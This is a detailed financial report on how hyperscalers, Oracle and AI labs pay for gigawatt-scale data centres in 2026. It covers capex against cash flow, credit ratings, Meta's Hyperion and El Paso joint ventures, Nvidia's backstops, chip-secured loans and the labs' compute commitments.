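On 30 October the rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative. S&P forecasts that Meta's capex will be $140 billion in 2026 and more than $225 billion in 2027 (IANS, *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns*, 2026). It expects free operating cash flow of minus $39 billion in 2026 and minus $71 billion in 2027 (Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News, *S&P Global revises Meta's outlook to 'negative' on AI spending*, 2026). It thinks the deficits could last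 beyond 2028.

Four days before S&P's decision, Meta launched a stock offering of about $35 billion, split between common shares and preferred shares that convert into common ones (Reuters, *Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion*, 2026). The offering was part of a larger plan, in which about $60 billion more would come from a new class of nonvoting shares that Meta intends to create in January 2027 (Hoffman, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*, 2026). Tuoi Tre News gives the total as $97.5 billion, which is nearly 90 percent of the $110 billion shortfall that S&P expects Meta to have over the two years. The bigger worry is 2028, when S&P expects Meta to cover its entire shortfall with debt.

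Meta has little cloud business, unlike Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion in third-quarter revenue. S&P thinks Meta has fewer ways than its peers to earn money from AI, but Meta disputes this.

### Oracle

Oracle was already spending more on capex than it generated in operating cash flow, $55.7 billion against $32 billion in the fiscal year to May 2026. According to LSEG, a financial data company, capex was 174 percent of operating cash flow, up from 47 percent in fiscal 2022. Oracle planned to raise $45–50 billion from lenders and shareholders.

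A single site, Stargate Abilene, cost about $31.2 billion, almost as much as Oracle's whole business generated that year. In 2026 S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, one step above junk, because of its heavy debts.

### How the companies do on the test

The next table compares Epoch AI's site costs with each company's accounts. The first column of figures uses the same periods as the table above. For Meta, the columns on yearly site cost use third-quarter operating cash flow multiplied by four, or $131 billion a year.

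| Company | Recent capex as share of operating cash flow | Yearly cost of 1 GW as share of operating cash flow | Yearly cost of 5 GW as share of operating cash flow | 5 GW built over three years, as share of 2026 capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 89% | 5% | 24% | 32% |
| Amazon | 125% | 5% | 25% | 29% |
| Microsoft | 74% | 5% | 26% | 33–37% |
| Meta | 106% | 6% | 32% | 45% |
| Oracle | 174% | 27% | 133% | 114% |

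All five companies can cover the yearly cost of a 1 GW site, though it would take over a quarter of Oracle's operating cash flow. A 5 GW site would take more than all of Oracle's operating cash flow each year, so Oracle can build on that scale only by raising outside money and repaying it with a tenant's rent.

Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft could each build a $190 billion, 5 GW site over three years with roughly a third of the capex they already plan. Alphabet and Amazon will each spend more than the site's full price in 2026 alone. Meta could also build one, but it would take nearly half of its current capex.

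But such a site would be one of many. According to CTech, analysts in July expected the five companies' combined operating cash flow to rise by about $340 billion between 2025 and 2027 and their capex to rise by about $534 billion, or $1.57 for each extra dollar of operating cash flow. S&P's more recent projection, which adds SpaceX (the owner of SpaceXAI), is for $1.3 trillion of capex in 2027, nearly three times the total for 2025. If Alphabet and Amazon spend $300 billion each and Meta spends $225 billion, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX would account for the remaining $475 billion or so.

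### Why negative free cash flow does not mean a company cannot pay

Free cash flow subtracts the whole price of a site up front, so a growing company can be profitable and short of cash at the same time. Amazon reported its highest operating margin ever in the quarter when its twelve-month cash shortfall reached $42.4 billion.

Alphabet's depreciation, a rough measure of what it needs to spend on replacing equipment, was $8.4 billion in the third quarter. That was less than a sixth of its capex, so most of the spending was probably expansion. If Alphabet had spent only enough to cover replacements, it would have had about $34 billion left over. That figure is a little high, because depreciation had grown 49 percent in a year and will keep rising as new chips come into use. Still, Alphabet could end its deficit by building less. Oracle has less freedom to do so because it has borrowed heavily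 for sites that must open before they can earn rent.

A company runs into trouble when it can't raise the difference on terms it is willing to accept. Credit ratings give some warning of this. S&P expects Meta's leverage, its debt relative to yearly earnings, to rise from 0.1 in 2025 to above 1.0, the threshold for its AA− rating, as early as 2027. S&P attributes the rise so far mainly to Meta's data centre leases, so leased sites still count in a credit rating. A negative outlook means a downgrade is possible within two years. A one-step cut would leave Meta well inside investment grade, but it would make Oracle's bonds junk, which many funds' rules bar them from buying.

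Amazon is also close to the leverage at which S&P would consider a downgrade, according to 冀. S&P keeps both companies' ratings high because their main businesses are still very profitable and predictable. Their future ratings depend on whether capex keeps growing faster than revenue and earnings.

Interest costs alone would not stop the largest companies from building a 5 GW site. At an assumed rate of 6 percent, borrowing the full price would cost $11.4 billion a year in interest, which is about 6 percent of Alphabet's yearly operating cash flow and 36 percent of Oracle's. Lenders have so far been willing to finance the buildout. By the end of August 2026, the five companies and SpaceX had raised more than $400 billion in debt and shares that year, nearly all of it for AI infrastructure. The spreads on the hyperscalers' bonds widened between September 2025 and July 2026, but from a very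 low level.

Government bond yields are a bigger concern than spreads, because every company's borrowing costs are based on them. Ten-year US yields had reached their highest since 2007. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, warned that AI could be the first part of the economy to struggle if rates stayed that high for more than a quarter or two. His warning applies most to companies that must keep borrowing to finish projects they have started.

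### Shareholders and the room to cut back

Shareholders have been less patient than lenders. On 22 July 2026, Alphabet raised its capex plan to as much as $205 billion and reported its first negative quarter. Its shares fell more than 7 percent the next day, even though cloud revenue had grown 82 percent, and an index of seven large technology companies fell 4.8 percent. Jason Lemire, chief investment officer at Bold Wealth Partners, told Wittenstein and Vlastelica that investors used to welcome more capex, but "now it is the less the better". Apple, which had avoided large AI investments, was heading for its best month in three years.

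The same thing happened in October, when Alphabet's shares fell more than 11 percent in after-hours trading, erasing over $280 billion of market value, and Amazon's fell 7 percent. Investors were not reacting only to capex. Google's search revenue had grown 12 percent, below the 15 percent analysts expected, and Amazon's sales forecast for the holiday season was cautious. Oracle's shares had already fallen 36 percent by July, but analysts still expected its spending to rise.

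A falling share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money by selling new shares, though it doesn't reduce the cash the company already has. Alphabet has plenty of room to sell shares. The October fall implies that it had been worth roughly $2.5 trillion, so an $84.8 billion share sale is only 3 or 4 percent of that. Meta's new shares will carry no votes, so it can raise money without weakening its existing voting shareholders' control. Investors who dislike the spending can sell their shares, but they will have little power to stop it.

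Companies can also free up cash by cutting what they pay shareholders. Alphabet bought back no stock in the third quarter of 2026, though it had done so a year earlier. In their latest full fiscal years before July, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta all generated enough free cash flow to cover their dividends and buybacks, so they had payouts they could cut. These savings soon run out. Alphabet has already made the saving on buybacks, and selling shares to raise cash while buying them back would defeat the purpose.

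The remaining option is to delay other capex. Amazon could postpone robots and satellites, and any of the companies could postpone sites that are still only planned. Chips already on order and buildings under contract are harder to cancel, and Alphabet's trillion dollars of commitments may limit how quickly it could slow down. The companies' ability to pay in 2027 and 2028 therefore depends partly on contracts they have already signed.

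### Training, users and cloud customers

Companies don't publish how much of their capex goes to training models, and most don't separate AI from other capex, but the cost of a single run gives some idea of the scale. A 100-day run on a whole 5 GW site would cost $11.5–14.5 billion, five times as much as on a 1 GW site. The 5 GW run would take about 5 to 7 percent of Amazon's planned capex for 2026, and any of the four bigger companies could afford it.

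Most of the money buys capacity that has to serve users and cloud customers for years. AWS and Google Cloud charge those customers directly. In the third quarter AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on $46 billion of sales, and Google Cloud made about $11 billion on $30.7 billion. Lenders can assess profits like these, but a training run by itself gives them nothing similar to assess. Jassy told investors that customers take up capacity almost as fast as Amazon installs it, and that the number of tokens AWS processes through Bedrock, its service for running AI models, had grown nearly seventeenfold in a year.

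Some of the customers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are AI developers that depend on outside money. A site's owner counts their orders as cloud revenue, but the labs may use much of the capacity for training and may pay for it with investors' money. These sales are weaker evidence that a site will earn back its cost than sales to an established business that uses AI every day.

Meta is the only user of Prometheus, its largest site, so no outside customer pays rent there. It has to recover the cost of training its Muse models and running them for its own users mainly through advertising, and S&P could not tell when the new revenue would exceed the rising costs.

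## How borrowing, leases and guarantees extend what companies can build

Outside investors supply much of the money that hyperscalers can't generate from their own businesses. Some of this is ordinary borrowing. In other deals, a separate company borrows to build a site, and the technology company promises to pay rent or to make up any loss in the site's value. *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Brown, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the largest technology companies need about $2.9 trillion for computing capacity through 2028, with more than half coming from outside investors.

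### The main instruments

A company that issues a corporate bond borrows in its own name and repays the debt from its whole business, so a slump in AI hurts the bondholders only if it threatens that business. According to 冀, the largest cloud companies sold almost $300 billion of bonds in the first three quarters of 2026, and S&P expected more than $400 billion for the year. Morgan Stanley's 2025 estimate, which Van Nieuwerburgh breaks down, included only about $200 billion of corporate debt over four years.

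With a long lease, a developer borrows to build the site and repays its lenders from the rent. The tenant avoids the construction bill but owes rent until the lease ends, even if it no longer needs the space. Lenders depend on that rent, so they look closely at the tenant's credit rating. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public rating, so they often rent through a hyperscaler that has one.

In a joint venture, a technology company and an investor own the site together. They usually hold it through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own one project and borrow against it. The vehicle's lenders can claim the site and its rent, but not the technology company's other assets unless it has given a guarantee. The owners' money, called equity, absorbs losses before the lenders' does.

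Companies can also borrow against their chips, which the lender can seize if the borrower stops paying. An analysis published by Chicago Booth estimates that specialist computing providers have borrowed about $35 billion against GPUs and other assets.

A backstop is a stronger company's promise to cover a weaker one's rent or debt, or a fall in an asset's value. It lets the weaker company borrow more, or at a lower interest rate, because lenders can turn to the stronger company if something goes wrong.

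| Instrument | Who owns the asset | Who owes the debt | Who loses if demand falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bond | the technology company | the technology company | its shareholders first, then bondholders if the whole company struggles |
| Long lease | the developer | the developer | the tenant until the lease ends, then the developer and its lenders |
| Joint venture | the partners, in agreed shares | usually a special-purpose vehicle | the partners, then the lenders |
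| Special-purpose vehicle | the vehicle | the vehicle | its owners, then its lenders |
| Loan secured on chips | the borrower | the borrower | the borrower's shareholders, then lenders left with old chips |
| Backstop | the original owner | the original borrower | the guarantor, up to any cap on its promise |

### Meta's Hyperion deal

Hyperion, Meta's 2 GW campus in Louisiana, combines most of these instruments. Meta began building it alone. In October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took an 80 percent stake in a joint venture for the campus, and Meta kept 20 percent. Meta (2025) put the development cost at about $27 billion, covering the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, and Blue Owl's funds paid about $7 billion in cash. The joint venture then paid Meta about $3 billion, which returned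 some of the money Meta had already spent.

Most of Blue Owl's money was borrowed. A special-purpose vehicle called Beignet sold $27 billion of bonds at 6.58 percent interest to PIMCO, a large bond investor, and others. Van Nieuwerburgh treats Beignet as the joint venture, while Meta describes the debt as funding part of Blue Owl's contribution. On either account, Meta isn't the borrower. Blue Owl put in only about $2.5 billion of equity, so debt makes up about 90 percent of the $30 billion total.

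Beignet borrowed more than Blue Owl's $21.6 billion share of the development cost, probably to cover interest during construction. That interest comes to about $1.8 billion a year, or $6.5 billion by the time Meta starts paying rent in June 2029.

Meta's rent will repay Beignet's bonds. Meta is the only tenant and has agreed to five successive four-year leases, which run until the bonds mature in 2049. The project's income is about 1.15 times its debt payments, according to 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*, a Chinese account of a Brookings podcast with Van Nieuwerburgh. At that ratio, if Beignet repays the debt in equal instalments over the 20 years, the rent would be roughly $2.9 billion a year, about 2 percent of Meta's current operating cash flow.

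Meta can leave part or all of the campus at the end of each four-year lease. The part it leaves then goes up for sale. Under a residual-value guarantee, Meta must pay the difference if that part sells for less than a minimum value set in the contract. For example, if the minimum were $20 billion and a buyer paid $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion.

The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation, until the last lease renewal date in 2045. If Meta renews then, it owes rent until the bonds mature. Lenders therefore have a claim on Meta for nearly the whole life of the debt, which is why S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta's own rating. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

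Blue Owl also receives a "debt-like guarantee" from Meta if the partnership falls apart, according to people interviewed for The Wall Street Journal's *Three AI Megadeals Are Breaking New Ground on Wall Street*. *Study*, from the investment newsletter findvalue23, adds that Meta must pay full rent from June 2029 even if construction is late, in return for later credits, and must cover costs above 105 percent of the budget. If these terms are right, Meta carries most of the risk of a site it only partly owns.

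### What Meta gains and what it pays

Meta leaves Beignet's debt off its balance sheet because it owns only a minority of the venture. It also leaves off the later leases and the guarantee. 许 explains that a company must record such obligations only if their likelihood reaches about 70 percent. Meta must either renew the leases or leave and pay under the guarantee, but neither outcome alone counts as likely enough to record, which Van Nieuwerburgh calls a "probability vacuum".

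Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Beignet paid at least 1 percentage point more interest than Meta would have paid on its own bonds, adding over $5 billion over the life of the debt. Meta pays this through higher rent, but it protects its credit rating and, in Van Nieuwerburgh's view, investors keep valuing its shares as those of a software company rather than an infrastructure owner. Investors soon judged the bonds safer than their original terms implied. Their price rose to 110 percent of face value, which means new buyers accepted a yield below 6 percent, according to highyieldharry in another investment newsletter, *Credit's role in the AI Buildout*.

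The joint venture pays for the site but not the chips. Epoch AI puts servers and networking at $26 billion per gigawatt, so equipping 2 GW would cost about $52 billion, nearly twice as much as developing the campus. This limits how much more Meta can build through such deals.

In July 2026, Meta formed its second venture of this kind, with the investment company BlackRock, to build a 1 GW campus in El Paso, Texas, that is due to start opening in 2028. Meta (2026) put the development cost at $14 billion. BlackRock's funds own 80 percent of the venture, and $12.5 billion of debt pays for part of their investment. Chips add $26 billion, which brings the full cost to about $40 billion. Meta pays $2.8 billion of the development cost and buys the chips, for a total of about $29 billion, so the same cash builds about 1.4 times as much as it would if Meta paid for everything itself.

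The El Paso guarantee sets a minimum value that starts at about $13 billion, slightly more than the debt, and falls over time. Lenders are again relying mainly on Meta. According to *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026), Meta's AI commitments total $454.5 billion, about three and a half times its yearly operating cash flow.

### Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia

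Amazon's borrowing arrangement of up to $80 billion, 冀 reports, is secured by hardware, the part of a site that Hyperion's bonds leave out. At Epoch AI's price, $80 billion would equip about 3 GW. If lenders can claim repayment from Amazon itself, the loan resembles an Amazon bond with extra security. If they can claim only the hardware, a sharp fall in chip prices could cause them losses even while Amazon remained financially healthy.

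Fluidstack, a start-up that supplies computing to large AI customers, rents capacity from TeraWulf, which builds and runs data centres. Alphabet reportedly backs part of Fluidstack's lease obligations and has received a stake in TeraWulf. If Fluidstack couldn't pay, Alphabet would have to cover the part it had backed, and its TeraWulf shares would probably fall at the same time. Until then, the promise requires no capex, so it doesn't affect Alphabet's free cash flow.

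Nvidia has made a much larger promise in Pike County, Ohio, where SB Energy, a company owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, is building a campus for OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) puts the campus at roughly 8 GW, with the first 800 MW expected by 2028. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* reports that OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease, and puts the campus at 10 GW. The 10 GW may refer to facility power and the 8 GW to IT power, since the ratio between the figures is about the usual ratio of facility power to IT power.

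In July, Nvidia had reportedly discussed a $250 billion backstop and $350 billion of chip financing (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). The August agreement was smaller, reportedly capping the backstop at $105 billion and covering an initial 4.25 GW. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*).

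Nvidia's backstop covers the value of the data centres, not OpenAI's rent (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). If OpenAI stopped paying, SB Energy could look for another tenant or a buyer, and Nvidia would owe money only if the site had lost enough value. The guarantee's cap is about $25 billion per gigawatt, nearly twice the development cost at El Paso, so it may also cover power plants or interest.

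In return, Nvidia becomes the only chip supplier, according to *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales* (Hess, 2026). Bernstein estimates that Nvidia makes about $10 billion of gross profit per gigawatt, so the first phase would earn it around $42 billion when the chips are installed, and more whenever OpenAI replaced them. Critics call such deals circular because a supplier's credit support helps finance its own sales. The arrangement is also riskier than Meta's guarantee, because Nvidia would probably have to pay during an AI slump, when its chip sales were also falling, whereas Meta could pay from its advertising revenue.

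For the period to 2028, the deal matters less than its size suggests. Only a tenth of the planned capacity is due by then.

### How much money is involved

The largest estimates cover different companies and periods, and they overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Source of estimate | What it measures | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| S&P | Debt and shares raised by six companies, January to August 2026 | over $400bn |
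| S&P | Six companies' spending on AI and data centres, 2025–2030 | over $7tn |
| Moody's | Spending by the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave, 2027 | over $1tn |
| Moody's | The five hyperscalers' adjusted debt, mid-2026 | about $770bn |
| Moody's | The five hyperscalers' other commitments, mid-2026 | $2.8tn |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | American investment in AI infrastructure, 2025–2032 | $10.3tn |

S&P's six companies are the five hyperscalers and SpaceX. Its spending estimate comes from EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). S&P expects all six to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and doesn't expect a recovery until 2029. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports that S&P generally assumes in its models that revenue will grow faster and capex growth will slow in 2028. If either happened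 a year late, the companies would have to borrow more.

On 1 December 2026, Moody's forecast that the hyperscalers and CoreWeave would spend $800 billion in 2026, compared with $644 billion of cash flow after dividends in the year to June (宋, 2026, *穆迪警告：美国六大AI企业2027年支出将突破1万亿美元*). The companies have $2.8 trillion of commitments, more than three times their adjusted debt, including $1 trillion of data-centre leases that have not yet begun. Moody's excludes most of these commitments from its measure of debt.

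Moody's also expects shortages of chips and electricity to slow American construction in 2027 and raise its cost, while demand for computing stays strong. That fits the view that delivery will limit the buildout that year. But Moody's warns that higher borrowing costs could eventually slow spending, especially at companies with less financial flexibility.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American companies will complete 183 GW of capacity by 2032 and start work on another 118 GW that will open later. The $10.3 trillion cost would average 3.63 percent of GDP a year. Spending on railways was about 2.2 percent of GDP during their busiest period, 1870–1890, according to 许. Highways and the telecoms boom were about 1.1 percent each, canals 0.66 percent and electrification 0.5 percent.

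The railway and AI figures are not fully comparable, because the railway figure excludes locomotives and carriages, while the AI figure includes chips and other IT equipment, which make up about two-thirds of the cost. AI buildings and power alone would come to about 1.2 percent of GDP, well below the railway figure. The AI estimate also assumes that developers complete a very large pipeline of projects. Economic growth affects the estimate less, since the AI share would still be about 3 percent even if the economy grew 4 percent a year after inflation.

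### Whether the debt is sound

Nobody has a full count of who owes what. Mark Habib, who leads S&P's work on digital infrastructure, told journalists in October that some guarantees may be absent from companies' disclosures and even from deals that S&P rates. He had no estimate of how much debt those guarantees might represent, EconoTimes reports.

Van Nieuwerburgh's preliminary count is $1.4 trillion of debt in structures like Hyperion's, with banks holding $700–800 billion of it. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system, hold some of the rest, and many of these funds also borrow from banks. If a project is 90 percent financed by debt, a 10 percent fall in its value wipes out the owners' equity, and lenders bear any further losses.

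Those losses could come at many sites at once, because a few AI companies account for much of the demand. Van Nieuwerburgh adds that a hyperscaler with too much capacity might move its work from rented sites to ones it owns. Judging by share prices, investors now see more of this shared risk. Shares in data-centre property companies used to move by about 0.5 percent on average when the American stock market moved by 1 percent, but in recent years they have moved by about 1 percent.

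Supporters of these deals point to strong tenants and long contracts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many investment vehicles funded long-term mortgages with short-term loans, and they failed when lenders refused to renew the loans. Beignet's debt lasts about as long as Meta's leases could run, so it doesn't depend on renewing short-term loans. PREA Quarterly (2026) reports that bond sales have eased an earlier worry that many data-centre loans would fall due together. Investors price Hyperion's bonds more like government debt than a bet on AI.

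Goldman Sachs's credit strategists reportedly argue that the hyperscalers have ample room to borrow and that their very high credit ratings provide some cushion for off-balance-sheet debts. Habib also saw no need to change ratings in October. Despite the warnings, Van Nieuwerburgh considers it too early to call the buildout a bubble or a threat to the financial system.

Loans for Hyperion and El Paso appear safest because lenders depend much more on Meta than on demand for one campus. That dependence also means the deals spread less risk than their ownership suggests. The main danger is that Meta's published debt understates what it owes, though S&P partly accounts for this in its rating.

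The case is weaker where the tenant or borrower has no large older business. According to an earlier report cited by EconoTimes, the yield on CoreWeave's high-yield bonds had reached about 15 percent, more than twice Beignet's 6.58 percent. AI infrastructure made up about 20 percent of new high-yield bonds in 2026, up from 5 percent in 2025, according to a fund manager quoted by 冀. If demand disappoints, lenders to such companies will suffer sooner, and borrowers like CoreWeave will be the first to lose access to new funding.

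Van Nieuwerburgh expects the sector to build too much at some point, as property developers have done in past booms. Brown reports an estimate from the same research that AI infrastructure must bring in $3.7 trillion of yearly revenue, about 9 percent of American GDP, within six years to earn a 10 percent return. If revenue falls short, long contracts can delay the losses but not eliminate them.

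### Short-lived chips and long debts

Chips are riskier collateral than buildings. A building and its power connection can serve several generations of computers, but a chip may lose most of its value in about five years as newer models do more work per watt. Van Nieuwerburgh compares chip loans with aircraft leasing, in which lenders finance expensive equipment that earns a steady income. But aircraft last much longer, and their value depends less on the next generation of technology.

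Suppose a company borrows $20.8 billion, 80 percent of the $26 billion cost of equipment for a 1 GW site, at 9 percent interest and repays it in equal yearly instalments.

| Length of loan | Yearly payment | Debt left after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $5.3bn | none |
| 10 years | $3.2bn | $12.6bn |

The ten-year loan is easier to afford at first, but after five years the company still owes about 60 percent of what it borrowed. If the chips are then worth little, the lender depends on the company's other income. The company may also need to borrow for replacement chips before it has paid for the old ones.

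A five-year loan avoids this if customers pay enough in those five years. Contracts that last as long as the loan make it safer still, if the customers can keep paying. Fixed rents in these contracts protect lenders if chip prices fall, but a customer paying well above the market rate has a strong reason to renegotiate. PREA Quarterly warns that in some deals GPUs are losing value faster than their leases are running down.

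Nvidia has reduced the risk for one borrower, CoreWeave, by agreeing to buy its unsold capacity until early 2032, in a deal worth $6.3 billion. The agreement, made in September 2025, lasts a little over six years, close to the useful life of the chips. According to the Chicago Booth analysis, the deal is a way for Nvidia to support the value of its own hardware, which makes lenders more willing to accept GPUs as security.

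Long-term debt on buildings also depends on chips, though less directly. Over a 20-year lease, a 1 GW campus would need four sets of equipment if each lasted five years, costing about $104 billion at today's prices. Meta has promised Hyperion's lenders rent or a guarantee payment, but it hasn't promised to keep buying chips. If Meta stopped buying them, the campus would need another tenant able to fill 2 GW, probably while other companies were also cutting back. The campus's value would then depend on whether power was still scarce enough to make an empty site with a working grid connection worth buying.

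## How OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI obtain clusters they cannot pay for alone

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing capacity. xAI, now SpaceX's AI business SpaceXAI, builds its own sites and rents part of them to rivals. Sales at all three are growing fast, but none has an older business that brings in cash on the scale of Google's search engine or Amazon's cloud, so they depend on investors and on their suppliers' borrowing.

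The table below applies the same test used for the hyperscalers, but with revenue instead of operating cash flow because OpenAI publishes no accounts. This makes the labs look better able to pay than they are, since running costs absorb most of their revenue. The quarterly figures come from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026).

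| Lab | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Same rate for a year | Yearly cost of 1 GW as share of that | Yearly cost of 5 GW as share of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.8bn | $67bn | 13% | 63% |
| OpenAI | $10bn | $40bn | 21% | 106% |
| SpaceX's AI business | $7.6bn | $30bn | 28% | 141% |

Any of the three labs could pay for a 1 GW site, and Anthropic has enough cash to buy five. But the labs have ordered far more computing capacity than that. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic, with deals that set only a maximum value counted at that maximum.

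### How a contract becomes a data centre

The cloud company or developer borrows against a lab's multi-year contract to build the site, much as it could borrow against a long lease. The lab starts paying as each part opens, using money from sales or new investors.

OpenAI agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle, several times Oracle's annual revenue. Oracle then borrowed money and sold shares to build the data centers, and it would still owe its lenders if OpenAI stopped paying. In November 2026 Oracle announced that it had all the funding it needed for its current round of investment, including money from its own suppliers, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026).

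Smaller developers have even less revenue of their own to fall back on. In an October 2026 *Adding It Up* article, the research newsletter Cape Fear Advisors compared AI labs' commitments to suppliers with those suppliers' annual revenue. The commitments were 3,133 times annual revenue at Nscale, a British computing provider, and 2,057 times at SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord in Ohio. Lenders to such companies are in effect lending to the lab or to whoever guarantees the deal.

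Labs accept long contracts because they are much cheaper. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects the prices below from company disclosures and an HSBC estimate.

| How long the customer must stay | Price per MW per year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months | about $40m | CoreWeave's short contracts |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | $22–50m | SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google |
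| 3 years | over $20m | recent contracts at IREN, a data-centre company |
| 5 years | $9.7–18.7m | IREN's deals with Microsoft and Nvidia |

Spread over five years, building costs are $8.6–11.4 million per megawatt per year. At CoreWeave's short-term price, a site would recover most of its total building cost within a year, but only if it stayed full. The cheapest five-year contract barely covers the building cost over its full term, though banks are more willing to lend against it than against short-term rentals. In exchange for the low price, the lab takes on the risk that it won't need the capacity in year four.

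### OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up nearly 50 percent from the second quarter and almost three times the figure a year earlier. Growth had been slower before that and picked up with demand for newer models and business products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

Comparisons with Anthropic understate OpenAI's sales because Anthropic counts what cloud companies sell on its behalf and OpenAI doesn't. Investors who adjusted for this had put OpenAI's annualized sales at about $70 billion, while OpenAI's own figure for the end of September was close to $50 billion.

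OpenAI is still losing money, so investors fund part of its computing. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company "remains far off from profitability". In November, OpenAI was raising more money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any stock-market listing until 2027.

OpenAI's best-known financing plan is Stargate. OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, announced it in early 2025 as a $500 billion joint venture to build 10 GW of data centres. That is $50 billion per gigawatt, close to what Nvidia quotes for a complete site. The partners would jointly finance and own the data centres, which would be dedicated to OpenAI's use.

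Much of Stargate has turned into ordinary supply contracts, and AIStockWire attributes all of Oracle's $300 billion to the Stargate deal. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the group had halted planned sites in Britain and Norway and declined to expand Abilene. Stargate's $500 billion was the amount the partners hoped to raise and spend, so it is a poor estimate of what OpenAI owes.

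OpenAI now reportedly expects to spend US$750 billion on computing by 2030, 25 percent more than the US$600 billion it expected earlier (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*).

### Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts became public when it prepared to sell shares. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times the figure a year earlier. The company reported a loss of $80 billion, nearly all of it from a rise in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares. Operations generated $3.9 billion in cash, and the company spent only $482 million on capex.

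Computing is Anthropic's largest cost, and most of it goes to developing models. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of the year the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. Revenue was rising faster than the computing bill, and by the second quarter Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on infrastructure, up from about 70 cents at the end of 2025. Growth then slowed, and third-quarter revenue was 45 percent above the second quarter's, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing by Anthropic's standards.

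Before its listing on 19 November 2026, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to Mowshowitz. The listing brought in another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The $131 billion and the listing proceeds total about $212 billion, more than any of the four largest hyperscalers held in cash and securities at the end of 2025.

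The commitments are larger still, and estimates vary with what they include. Kahn counts at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and up to $750 billion when chip leases are included. Tully finds $630 billion in seven contracts, and Mowshowitz estimates roughly $800 billion. About $400 billion involves Google's TPUs, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

Anthropic may get some of those TPUs through a structure like Meta's at Hyperion, applied to chips. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a special-purpose vehicle that would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, would protect the lenders holding the safest debt against a fall in the chips' value. At Epoch AI's price for servers and networking, $36 billion would equip about 1.4 GW.

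Anthropic is also starting to buy chips itself and install them in data centers that other companies run. Its capex should therefore rise sharply from $482 million per half-year. Owning the chips lets Anthropic avoid paying a supplier's profit margin, but it takes the loss if the chips age faster than it expects.

### SpaceXAI

SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, up from $813 million a year earlier. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the growth to computing leases, SpaceXAI's Grok models and the purchase of Cursor, along with reported deals with Anthropic and Google.

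The business spent $16.44 billion on capex in the same quarter, more than twice its revenue. Even if all of that revenue had gone to capex and none to wages or electricity, SpaceX would have needed almost $9 billion from other sources. It raised $75 billion when it listed in June, enough for between four and five quarters of capex at that rate.

SpaceXAI rents out computing capacity as well as developing its own AI, and one of its main customers is Anthropic, a competitor. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* puts Anthropic's contract for Colossus 1 and 2 at up to $45 billion through May 2029. The full amount, spread evenly over three years, would be $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of the AI business's current revenue.

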